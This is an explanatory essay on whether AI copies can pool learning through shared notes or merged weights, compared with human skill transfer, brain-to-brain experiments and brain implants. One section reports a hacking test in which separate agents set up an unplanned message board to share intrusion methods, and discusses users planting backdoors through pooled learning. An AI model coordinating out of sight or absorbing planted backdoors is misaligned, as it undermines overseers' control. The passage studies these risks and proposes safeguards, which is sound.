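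In writing, the merged notes and the model trained on everyone's data did worse on the criteria the experts shared and better on their personal ones. This was unexpected, because the experts' lessons about shared standards point in the same direction, while their personal tastes should partly cancel out. Disagreement among the experts therefore can't fully explain the losses. Wang and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The agent already wrote well before learning, so it had little room to improve. The experts had also been correcting an agent that never changed, which is less useful than correcting the faults that remain after an agent has learned. They conclude that integrating people's divergent expertise "remains an open challenge".

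The two experiments also differ in scale. The phone-packing policy learned from nearly ten thousand attempts at one job with one measure of success, whereas each merged agent learned from a hundred sessions with five people who wanted somewhat different things. Most occupations probably include both work with a clear measure of success and work where people want different things. In nursing, for example, it is clear whether an injection has reached the vein, but nurses disagree about how to talk to a frightened patient.

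### Shared written memory

Several groups tested pooling through shared notes in 2026. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested agents on customer service at a bank. An agent talked to a simulated customer, searched about 700 policy documents and changed entries in a database, and it succeeded only if the database ended up exactly right. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that" to a shared store. In one version of the experiment it learned only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

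The agents attempted each of the 97 tasks four times. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without the store, 10.3% when it learned from the verdict alone and 17.0% when it also received corrections. Corrections raised the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model then read the rules that the other had written. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet's rules, well above its results with its own, and Sonnet reached 31.4% with Mistral's. Models can therefore pool what they learn through notes even when their weights can't be averaged.

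The lessons were narrow, however, and nearly all of the improvement came from meeting the same situation again. An agent meeting a task for the first time did about as well as an agent with no store, even though the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes the memory system, argue that this is more than looking up stored answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the agent has to recognise that a rule applies. Such learning could be worth a lot to a bank whose thousand copies keep meeting the same few hundred situations, though it is much less than learning the job of a bank clerk.

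Patel's argument needs copies working in many different jobs, where a single shared memory may hardly help. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested several forms of memory on a mix of 398 problems of seven kinds, including repairing software, playing poker, forecasting sales and serving bank customers. It scored each form on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the same model without memory and 1 means a perfect result. A single history of everything that had happened scored 0.015 on average over four models, and made one of them, Claude Opus 5, slightly worse. When a language model sorted the problems into groups and gave each group its own history, the score rose to 0.222. Letting the language model also choose among five kinds of memory raised it to 0.280. This last version also cost 65% to 72% less to run than the single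 history, because the models had less to read.

For these agents, pooling across jobs worked much better when most of what they had learned was kept separate. Notes about poker get in the way of forecasting sales. This is quite different from Patel's picture of a single mind that knows every job, though an employer might not notice the difference as long as each copy gets the notes it needs. The problems also arrived one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when thousands of copies write to the memory at once.

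Selection also matters within a single kind of work. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three agents that explored separate worlds in the building game Minecraft for 30 game days. The agents shared short programs they had written for tasks in the game, along with written lessons that a language model regularly merged and corrected. Between 62% and 65% of the programs that an agent ran came from another agent. One measure of progress was whether agents obtained obsidian, a material that takes a long series of steps to get. Six of 30 agents obtained it with the full system, two of 30 did when they shared nothing, and none did when they passed on their written lessons without any merging or correction. These numbers are too small to show which part of the system made the difference, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, but they are consistent with the results from Meta.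 An agent that receives every lesson separately may have trouble finding the useful rule among many accounts of the same accident.

Agents of different designs can also add lessons to a shared bank. In *EpiCon*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) built such a bank for tasks that involve images, such as reading documents and maps. When a second agent system added its lessons to the bank, the first system's average score across eleven tests rose by 2.6 points.

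### Whether written notes are enough

In his August 2026 predictions for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel repeats his claim that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people if it can only pass what it learns from one session to the next by writing files. To show why, he uses the example of saxophone students who never learn to play by reading one another's notes.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2025. He called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". In his view, language models already pick up subtle information quickly from context, and they disappoint people like Patel because hardly anyone gives them the relevant information. By one model's estimate, everything he had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens. That would fit into an existing model's context, but he had never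 tried it. He expected context management to improve in 2026 but to need more work before it felt like rapid adaptation, perhaps in 2027. He also thought it a mistake to demand that machines learn as people do, and compared the industry to engineers turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into an airliner rather than trying to build a bird. He conceded that this kind of learning might not produce what AI leaders call superintelligence.

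In reply to the saxophone example, Zvi Mowshowitz was confident that with enough attempts he could write a program that made a robot play the instrument essentially perfectly. This points to a gap in Patel's analogy. A student who reads a description of how to play still has to learn to do it, but a copy that receives a working program can run it at once. The Minecraft agents shared skills this way. The method only works for skills that someone can write as a program, and it's hard to see how anyone would write one for calming an angry customer.

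Wang and colleagues made some of the few direct comparisons between giving agents notes and changing their weights. On 30 new tasks in each field, agents with notes gained 3.3 points in writing and 2.2 in charts, while agents with changed weights gained 5.0 points in both. The comparison is rough because different people had taught the two groups. In writing, agents using either method picked up 70% to 74% of what experts taught about terminology and the conventions of the field, but only 42% to 43% of what they taught about how to frame a problem and how specific to be. Changing the weights had a clear practical advantage, since it left agents with 63% to 88% less text to read for each task.

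In office work, over about twenty tasks, putting the lessons in the weights helped somewhat more than writing them down, but the difference was much smaller than the saxophone example suggests. The example fits the robots better, because nobody has shown that a robot can learn to seat a charger in its compartment by reading another robot's notes. Neither experiment comes close to a year of learning on the job, which is what Patel has in mind.

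The dispute over notes complicates Patel's larger argument about merging. If lasting skill has to go into the weights rather than into notes, as he says, copies that learn separately will drift apart, and someone will have to combine their weights. His argument then depends on a step that he admits may be hard but discusses in only one sentence.

One way round this problem, as with the robot fleet, is to keep a single set of weights and update it often from everyone's experience. Patel imagines a base model that learns every day from millions of sessions. Sharing weights is also cheaper. He points out that a large model uses its chips efficiently only when one set of weights is producing thousands of pieces of text at once, more than 2,400 by his estimate for a model like DeepSeek V3. A person with a private set of weights might pay over a hundred times as much for the same computation. Large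 companies could afford their own weights, but most other users would probably have to share.

### What companies offer now and what Patel expects

Companies usually keep training and use separate, according to Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. A company may collect feedback, train a new version, test it and then release it. Slow pooling is therefore already possible, since feedback from many users can shape the next version. Oxford AIGI adds that companies reveal little about how often they update their models.

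Two other products come closer to learning on the job. One is memory across conversations, which ChatGPT and Claude were both adding in 2025, according to Lambert. The other is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which lets a customer train a small set of extra weights while the main model stays frozen. Transformer compares this to sticking a note with your own changes into a cookbook. Google offers LoRA for its Gemini models through its Vertex AI service, and each set of extra weights needs only about as much memory as a short phone video. Transformer reports that the technique works for small updates but not for larger ones. Wang and colleagues averaged sets of LoRA weights in their study, the kind that companies can already make for their customers.

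Some researchers think the remaining obstacles are smaller than they look. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method he helped develop. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that methods for learning in the weights may be closer than people assume.

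Patel also expects the leading company's advantage to grow faster once such learning works, because the best model would attract the most use and learn the most from it. Companies would also release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it to the public in June 2026, and Patel thinks a delay like that would then mean four months of lost learning. Customers would find it hard to leave, since changing to another company's AI would be like dismissing an employee who has spent months learning the business. He also expects AI models to become more different from one another as they have different experiences. Pooling would reduce these differences within a company by spreading each copy's experience to all the others, so models might differ mainly between companies.

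Pooling what AI copies learn depends on access to what happens at work. Patel thinks AI companies may charge less to customers who let a model learn from their sessions, and withhold their best models from customers who don't.

### Problems that arise when users pool their learning

When agents serving different users pool what they learn, a lesson from one client's files could reach a competitor. A real service could copy a simple safeguard from Yuan and colleagues' Minecraft agents, which each kept the record of what had happened to them private and shared only general lessons, without places or dates. This would protect a patient's name, but it wouldn't protect a law firm's best way of winning a certain kind of case, because that is a general lesson. The lessons most valuable to pool may often be the ones that clients most want to keep private.

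Conflicting preferences may be easier to handle. Wang and colleagues found that about 69% of an expert's criteria were shared by most of the other experts. A company could put those criteria into the common model and keep the rest in each user's own notes. But when Wang and colleagues tried merging for writing, the shared standards suffered, which shows that the two are hard to separate. Sorting memory by user as well as by task might help, since it would keep one expert's dislike of lists from being applied to another who wants them.

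The more serious worry is a user who teaches the model something harmful on purpose. Someone who talks a model into misbehaving now usually affects one conversation, but might affect every copy if the copies pool what they learn. Patel asks how a company could stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden tendency that appears only in certain circumstances. He says that almost all current methods for making AI behave well assume fixed weights, and that he knows of little research on models whose weights keep changing.

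Written lessons can be partly protected. The banking agents could save a rule only after a conversation ended and they knew the result, which kept their confident mistakes out of the store, and a filter rejected malicious entries. But the feedback in that experiment was always correct. Tablan and colleagues note that real feedback may be late, missing or wrong. A user who wanted to plant a bad lesson could also give false feedback that seemed to confirm it. The robot team had its own operators judge every attempt, but a service with millions of users has no comparable check.

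Constant learning also makes a single round of tests before release less informative. Patel therefore opposes writing such tests into law now, and says that if governments want to evaluate AI companies, monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense. Inspectors would need to examine the copies together as well as one at a time. Philip and colleagues describe a recent OpenAI test of hacking ability in which separate agents set up an unplanned message board and used it to share ways of breaking into systems. Together the agents gained abilities that no single agent had. Philip and colleagues recommend strict limits on who can read a shared memory, records of where each entry came from, and tests of the combined system.

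## Why a learned skill cannot be copied from one brain to another

The 96 robots that packed phones did not have to teach one another, but a person who packs phones well can only show a colleague how, and the colleague then has to practise. Patel assumes this difference in the second step of the argument. The best-known explanation comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible.

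### Knowledge that fits only one brain

Engineers make digital chips so precisely that the same program gives the same results on any of them. This precision takes a lot of energy, but if a machine is lost, the owner can load the model's weights onto another. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton contrasts this with a computer that learns on low-power analog parts, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. No two such parts behave exactly alike, and the computer would learn to exploit the peculiarities of its own parts without anyone having to measure them. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because what the computer has learned is lost when the hardware fails.

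Copying a learned setting between devices that differ can give the wrong result. Suppose a device multiplies its input by a setting it has learned and by a gain that is fixed in each device but differs between devices. With a setting of 3 and a gain of 2, it multiplies its input by 6. A second device with the same setting but a gain of 1.5 multiplies by only 4.5, and would need a setting of 4 to do the same job. That is easy to correct with one setting and known gains. But a brain has about 100 trillion connections, and nobody knows how each neuron differs from its counterpart in another brain, or whether it has a counterpart at all.

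Hinton thinks brains are mortal computers in this sense. In a June 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said that knowing the strength of every connection in the interviewer's brain wouldn't help him, because his own neurons behave a little differently and are wired differently.

The remaining option is imitation, in which a younger device adjusts itself until its answers resemble an older one's. This is called distillation, and human pupils get a poor version of it. A student model can be trained on the probability its teacher gives to every possible next token, while an apprentice joiner sees only which chisel the master picks up, not how close the master came to choosing another. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes Hinton describing teaching someone quantum mechanics as "a long, painful process". Hinton added that whenever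 one model learns something, all the others know it, though this is true only of copies that train together.

The gears to ascension (2023), a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, doubted in the post *Hinton* that imitation is the only way to transfer a skill. One could also scan the hardware and train an AI to convert the scan into settings for a different device. In the made-up device, this means finding the gains. The converted settings would be inexact, but imitation could then improve them, and the two methods together might transfer more than imitation alone. The objection seems right in principle. Mortal computation makes copying hard, and how hard depends on what people can measure and change in a living brain.

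### How large the gap is

Hinton estimates that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits and that people pass on about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. In a 2025 podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes, and that machines are billions of times better than people at sharing information. The abstract for his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol gives a lower figure, millions of times. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives no ratio but also lists high communication bandwidth among the advantages that could take an AI beyond human ability.

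In 2019, the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speech in all of them conveys about 39 bits per second. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language, according to CNRS in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. Differences in speech rate roughly compensate for this. A speaker whose syllables carry 5 bits would need about eight of them a second to match someone speaking five 8-bit syllables a second.

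For a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each, the comparison is

10¹² weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,000 years

Reciting 16 trillion bits of information aloud would take a person more than 11,000 years, even without sleep. A network link that carries 400 gigabits a second could transfer the same information in 40 seconds.

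The comparison overstates the gap, mainly because most of those bits are not newly learned. Suppose a copy spends a day training on 10 million tokens of case files. With a vocabulary the size of Solar's, each token carries at most about 18 bits, so the files hold at most about 180 million bits. Another copy with the same starting weights, training program and random numbers could process the same files and arrive at exactly the same new weights. The files therefore contain everything new in the exchange, and they take up about a ninety-thousandth as much space as the weights. Sending the weights instead means the other copies don't have to repeat the training. Hinton's figure looks more reasonable when many copies pool what they learn at once. Ten thousand copies with different files could together add up to 1.8 trillion new bits, though far fewer in practice, since text is predictable and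 files overlap.

Speech also achieves more than its rate of 39 bits a second suggests. *Characterizing the Typical Information Curves of Diverse Languages* describes how listeners predict the coming words and build up the meaning as a sentence goes on. The 39 bits measure how hard the next syllable is to guess, not how much the listener gets out of it. If one nurse tells another that a patient is going into shock, a few words call up years of training, and the second nurse knows what to do. An accountant who hears the same words receives just as many bits but can do almost nothing with them. So speech works best between people who already share a skill and is least useful to those who still need to learn it.

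Training takes years probably less because speech is slow than because the learner's brain has to make its own changes, and for many skills it makes them only through practice. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), includes one estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits. At 39 bits a second, someone could say that much aloud in ten months of continuous talk. The estimate looks low for an organ with 100 trillion connections, but even if it were right, nobody would expect an accountant to become a surgeon after ten months of listening.

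### Reading, translating and writing

To give a learner the skill without practice, someone would have to read the connections that hold it in the expert's brain, work out which changes would have the same effect in the learner's brain, and make those changes. Progress on one of these problems may not help much with the other two.

Reading the brain's connections is possible only in dead tissue and on a tiny scale. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps about a cubic millimetre of brain that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The researchers cut the sample into thousands of thin slices and photographed each with an electron microscope. It contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole human brain is more than a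 million times as large.

Even a perfect map of an electrician's brain would not show where her skill was. With an AI model, one can subtract the starting weights from the trained ones to see what training changed. No one has a saved copy of the electrician's brain from before her apprenticeship to make the same comparison. Even with such a copy, the differences would include the effects of everything else she experienced in those years, as well as what she learned about wiring houses.

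Bostrom emphasised the obstacle of translation. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of his book, he thought downloading from one brain to another was infeasible because brains have no standard format and each represents concepts in its own way. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he says a billion copies of one program could synchronise what they know every hour. He did not expect this to work between every pair of digital minds.

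Genetics partly supports this view. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or about 6 billion bits at 2 bits each, which is far too few to specify each of a brain's 100 trillion connections. Genes can supply general rules for wiring a brain, but chance and experience must settle the details, even in identical twins. In this respect, two brains are like neural networks that started with different random weights. As with the swapped units, the same work can end up in different places.

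Even within a single brain, the neural activity behind a learned skill changes over time. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed the same neurons for weeks in mice running through a virtual maze that they had already learned. The mice kept performing well, while many of the neurons became active at different times in the task or stopped being active during it. A translation between two brains might therefore need regular updating.

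The best evidence against Bostrom comes from monkeys. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, recorded neurons in the motor cortex, which helps control movement, while three monkeys moved a handle towards one of eight targets. At each moment a recording gives a list of firing rates, one for each neuron. The researchers reduced this list to ten numbers that capture the main ways in which the neurons fire together. They then searched for two fixed tables of multipliers, A and B, that would make the monkeys' numbers rise and fall together as closely as possible:

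A × (first monkey's ten numbers) ≈ B × (second monkey's ten numbers)

If, say, the first monkey's strongest pattern corresponds to the second monkey's third strongest, the tables can put them back in line.

After this alignment, neural activity in two monkeys was nearly as similar as activity in one monkey on different trials in the same session, a result that held over 126 comparisons. A program trained to predict one monkey's hand movements from its neurons could predict a second monkey's almost as well as a program trained on the second monkey. Alignment also worked while the monkeys were still planning a movement, and a program trained on one monkey could then identify which target another was planning to move toward. The match was weaker in four mice that pulled a joystick, perhaps because the mice moved less consistently.

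Safaie and colleagues also tested whether the monkeys' brain activity matched simply because their movements were similar. They trained artificial networks to produce much the same movements from different internal patterns, and the activity of these networks aligned poorly. Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar activity, so the match between the monkeys presumably reflects the brain structure their species shares.

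Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth found something comparable in people. They had earlier built a decoder that turns brain scans into a rough paraphrase of the story a person is hearing. It needed about 16 hours of scans from each person, and a decoder trained on one person worked badly on another. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), they scanned a new person for about an hour while that person listened to stories or watched silent films. Other people had already been scanned with the same material, so a program could learn to convert between the scans. The existing decoders then recovered the gist of stories that the new person heard later.

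So brains of one species don't use wholly unrelated codes, and a strong version of Bostrom's claim looks wrong. But each of these alignments compared brains doing something both could already do. A novice's brain doesn't produce the activity of a trained electrician's, so the two can't be aligned on that skill. One could align them on what they have in common and hope that the conversion extends to the missing skill. Tang and Huth's conversion did extend to new stories, but the listeners all understood the language. The results of Safaie and colleagues are less encouraging, because activity matched much less well between two related tasks in one monkey than between two monkeys doing the same task.

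Sharing a pattern of brain activity would not transfer a skill either. Like the activations that AI copies might exchange, the pattern reflects what a brain is doing at the moment, while the ability to do it again lies in the connections. Many arrangements of connections could produce the same ten numbers. The expert's skill also suits the expert's body. The taxi driver's brother may have longer arms than she does, so her driving habits would have to be adjusted to fit them.

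Writing a skill into a learner's brain means making the right changes there. An electrode can't set a chosen connection to a chosen strength, because it excites whatever cells lie near its tip. Researchers can, however, alter a whole bundle of connections together. In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) modified rats so that light would activate nerve fibres leading to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. They paired the light with electric shocks until the rats feared the light. One series of light pulses then weakened the fibres' connections, and the rats lost their fear. Another series strengthened the connections and brought the fear back.

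This is real control over a memory, but it resembles turning a single dial up and down. Learning a skill such as driving changes a vast number of connections, strengthening some and weakening others. Many of them probably serve other skills too, so the interference that spoils merged models could also spoil a rewritten brain. With a model, an engineer who sees a bad merge can go back to the saved weights and start again.

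### What researchers have moved between brains

Researchers have sent signals from one brain to another, and some have planted something like a memory, but none have given an animal a complex skill it could use without practice.

Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues (2013) linked pairs of rats in *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*. A light showed the first rat which of two levers to press for water. A computer recorded the rat's motor cortex as it chose and converted the activity into electrical pulses in the same region of the second rat's brain, with more pulses for one lever than for the other. The second rat had only the pulses to go by. It chose the right lever up to about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a choice between two equally likely levers, and with mistakes equally common in both directions, that accuracy conveys

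1 + 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) ≈ 0.12 bits per trial

Only a signal passed between the rats. The second rat already knew how to press levers for water, and it had learned through ordinary training what the pulses meant, so a buzzer could have conveyed the same information.

An experiment reported in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler and colleagues, 2013) came closer to transferring an ability between brains. Rats had to press one lever, wait, and then press the other, so they had to remember which they had pressed first. The donor rats had practised with long waits, while the recipients had learned the task without any wait. The experiment targeted the hippocampus, a region important for memory. While a donor and a recipient each did the task, a computer extracted the donor's firing patterns that went with success and stimulated the recipient's hippocampus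 to match. The recipients then did better on trials with a wait.

The recipient rats seem to have received help with remembering from a donor that was working on the same problem at that moment. This is more like being prompted than learning a lesson. The experiment doesn't show that a recipient could have kept doing as well after the donor and the stimulation were gone. It is still relevant to the problem of translation, because patterns from one rat were of some use in another.

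*Inception of memories that guide vocal learning in the songbird* (Zhao, Garcia-Oscos and colleagues, 2019) describes a lasting effect on birds' songs, produced by stimulating their brains. A young zebra finch normally memorises an adult's song and then practises until its own song resembles it. The researchers modified neurons in young birds so that light would activate a pathway into a brain area that controls song, then gave the birds pulses of light in place of a tutor. The length of the pulses influenced the length of the elements in the birds' later songs.

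The finches had acquired a memory from outside that guided their behaviour, which neither pair of rats was shown to do. But the memory held only the lengths of song elements. A song also needs the right sounds, and the birds still had to practise to sing. The memory also did not come from another brain, since the researchers chose the length of the pulses themselves. They had solved a small part of the problem of writing a memory into a brain, without having to read one from another brain or translate it.

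The best-known human experiment, *BrainNet* (2019), used no surgery. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues had groups of three people play a simplified version of Tetris, in which a falling block must fit into a gap. Two senders could see the whole screen. Each decided whether the block needed turning and answered by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates. Electrodes on the scalp detected which light the sender was looking at. The third person, the receiver, couldn't see the gap and got each answer through a magnetic pulse to the back of the head, which produced a flash of light for "turn" and no flash for "don't turn". The senders then saw what the receiver had done and could send a correction.

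Five groups averaged 81% correct. When the researchers corrupted one sender's messages, the receivers learned to trust the other sender. However, all three players understood the game beforehand, and each message was a yes or a no, which the senders could have conveyed faster by speaking.

Lu, Wang and Luo (2020), in *An optical brain-to-brain interface supports rapid information transmission for precise locomotion control*, recorded from neurons that control running speed in one mouse and used light to drive the same type of neuron in another. The second mouse closely copied the first mouse's changes of speed, and information passed about a hundred times as fast as in earlier links. This worked because both mice had neurons of an identifiable type that did the same job, so the signal needed hardly any translation. The second mouse already knew how to run, and the link only controlled its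 speed.

Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) apparently transferred something learned from one sea slug to another without linking their brains. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization in Untrained Aplysia*, they describe giving slugs mild electric shocks, which made them pull in their siphons for much longer when touched. They then took RNA, a molecule that cells make from their genes, from the shocked slugs' nervous systems and injected it into slugs that had not been shocked. When touched, these slugs kept their siphons in for about 40 seconds, much as if they had been shocked themselves. But the injection only made the slugs more sensitive in general, which is very different from teaching them a particular sequence of actions. It is hard to see how a dissolved molecule could carry the layout of a learned skill to the right places in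 another brain.

### How people pool skills without copying them

Patel's second step is only that people can't pool skills the way copies of a model can. People do pool skills in other ways, and have become much better at it. *SRG 4* mentions writing and printing, faster communication, and better systems of trade and government among the changes that have made organisations smarter. A book has one of the advantages of a skill file, since a million people can use it without using it up. It can also preserve some of what its author learned after the author dies.

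How much a text can pass on depends on what its readers can already do. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a list of 19 checks. Surgical teams had to confirm the patient's identity before cutting, for example, and count the sponges afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The list worked by getting people to use knowledge they already had, not by making surgeons more skilled with a knife, though with no comparison group some of the improvement may have had other causes.

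Ontario then told its hospitals to use such lists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results at 101 of them before and after the change. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and some teams may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. The hospitals could easily copy the list, but each operating team still had to learn to use it well, which is roughly what we would expect from Patel's saxophone example.

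Tools can pass on a skill more fully than instructions do. A person who uses a calculator doesn't need to learn long division, because the designers have built the procedure into the machine. But tools, like the programs that the Minecraft agents shared, work only for procedures that somebody can specify.

Institutions go further by making it unnecessary for one person to have every skill. A hospital employs both nurses and electricians, so no nurse has to learn wiring. For most practical purposes, the hospital has the combined skills that Patel wants to put into a single model. However, its members have to spend time explaining things to one another, and no single mind brings both trades' knowledge to a problem.

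If training a nurse takes three years, ten thousand nurses need thirty thousand years of training in total, and the next ten thousand will need as much again. A model would need to learn nursing only once. Schools save teachers' time by having one teacher instruct thirty pupils, but each pupil still has to practise. When an experienced nurse retires, the hospital keeps only her notes and what her younger colleagues learned from working beside her.

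## Connecting a human brain to a machine

If a machine could connect to a nurse's brain and pass on her skills, a hospital would lose less when she retired. Sutskever has proposed such a connection for a different purpose. Near the end of their interview, he and Patel discussed how people might live alongside powerful AIs in the long run. Each person could have an AI that earned money for them and argued for their interests in politics. It would send occasional short reports, and the person would answer, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever thought this precarious because the person would no longer be taking part.

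Sutskever's alternative was for people to become "part-AI with some kind of Neuralink++". The AI's understanding would be "transmitted wholesale" to the person, who would then be fully involved in whatever the AI was doing. Sutskever said he disliked this solution but thought it was the answer. He didn't say how it would work before Patel changed the subject.

Sutskever wanted people to stay involved in their AIs' affairs, but receiving an AI's understanding "wholesale" would mean acquiring many of the skills needed to do its job. To understand a lawsuit as well as an AI lawyer does, a person would need much of a lawyer's training in addition to the facts of the case. Neuralink++ would therefore have to transfer skills, which existing implants were not built to do.

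### How an implant reads the brain

Neurons signal by firing, or producing brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode can detect. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, got his implant in January 2024. An accident had left him paralysed from the neck down. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads lined with electrodes into his motor cortex. The threads run to a device about the size of a quarter, which sends signals to a computer by radio.

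The computer runs a decoder, a program that turns firing into commands. To set it up, the user imagines following a moving target on a screen, and the program works out how each neuron's firing changes with the direction he has in mind. The simplest decoder is a sum:

speed to the right = w₁ × (r₁ − b₁) + w₂ × (r₂ − b₂) + …

Here r₁ is the first neuron's current firing rate, b₁ is its usual rate, and w₁ is a number the program has fitted. Suppose one neuron usually fires 10 times a second but fires 30 times a second when the user wants to go right. If its w is 0.5, it adds 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10 to the speed. A second neuron has a w of −0.4 and is firing 5 times a second less than usual, so it adds −0.4 × (−5) = 2, and the cursor moves right at a speed of 12. Real decoders combine many more neurons, often with a neural network.

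A brain implant can lose many electrodes and still read movement signals, because many neurons carry overlapping information about the same movement. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, but some of Arbaugh's threads slipped out of place and left only about 150 working, according to the website Live in the Future. After engineers retuned the decoder, he controlled the cursor better than he had before the threads moved.

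Getting the recordings out of the head is harder than one might expect. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) gives figures for Neuralink's device, which records about 200 million bits a second but can send only about 1 million. A transmitter inside the skull can't use much power without heating the tissue. With a realistic budget of 10 milliwatts, and ordinary radio that needs 10 nanojoules for each bit, the limit is

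0.01 joules per second ÷ 0.00000001 joules per bit = 1,000,000 bits per second

Compression that keeps every detail would shrink the recordings less than tenfold, because much of the signal is random noise. The implant therefore has to discard most of the data and send a summary, such as the times when neurons fired. This limit may not last, since a link that needed only a picojoule per bit, a ten-thousandth as much, could send 480 million bits a second on about half a milliwatt.

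### What people could do with implants by late 2026

More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by November 2026, up from the 21 that Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported in January. Seven people received implants at one London hospital in the last three months of 2025, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Participants use the implants to control computers, phones and robotic arms.

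Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has now let the company start a pivotal trial, the late stage that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. The implant remains experimental in the United States. China has gone further, and its regulator has approved an implant made by the company Neuracle, the only one on the market there as of July, according to Qian (2026), in *Can Ultrasound Brain-Computer Interfaces Overtake on the Bend?*

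Researchers measure cursor control by having the user pick one square after another from a grid. If the grid has N squares, the rate is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (right choices − wrong choices) ÷ seconds

Choosing 49 correct squares a minute on a grid of 900, with no mistakes, comes to 8 bits a second. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8.0, while its own engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured about 5 to 6 bits a second for a mouse and less than half a bit for an interface that needs no surgery. That study calculated its rates from the size and distance of the targets, so its figures are only roughly comparable with Neuralink's. Still, a good implant now lets a paralysed person point at things nearly as fast as other people do.

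Speech implants record from brain areas that control the lips, tongue and throat while the person tries to talk. A decoder estimates which sounds the person is attempting, and a language model picks the most likely words. In 2023 a team at Stanford reached 62 words a minute, but got about 24% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis got 2.5% wrong with the same size of vocabulary. Their participant, a man with ALS, had 256 electrodes and talked at about 32 words a minute when he set his own pace. According to Neurotech Reports, the Davis researchers have since worked on producing a voice in real time. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, August 2026) describes people using speech implants at home, at speeds approaching those of natural conversation.

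Part of this success is due to the language model, which uses patterns in English to predict a word when the signal is unclear. The implant therefore only has to send enough information to distinguish the intended sentence from other likely ones.

### Why writing is harder

An interface writes to the brain by stimulating it, usually with small electric currents that make nearby neurons fire. A decoder can often infer an intention even when it misses most of the relevant neurons, but stimulation doesn't have this margin for error because it has to produce a pattern of firing that the rest of the brain can use. For nearly everything except simple sensations and movements, nobody knows what that pattern would be. Boxuan Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, lists limited control over stimulation among the field's main practical problems, along with recordings that become unreliable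 over time.

Sending signals into the nervous system works best at its edges, where researchers know roughly what each nerve fibre carries. Cochlear implants, which more than a million people have received, stimulate the hearing nerve with at most about two dozen electrodes. The sound is strange at first, and users learn to understand speech through it over weeks or months. Researchers have also produced feelings of touch by stimulating the cortex directly. In 2021 a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm with one implant received touch from its fingers through another, and his typical time for grasping and moving an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10.

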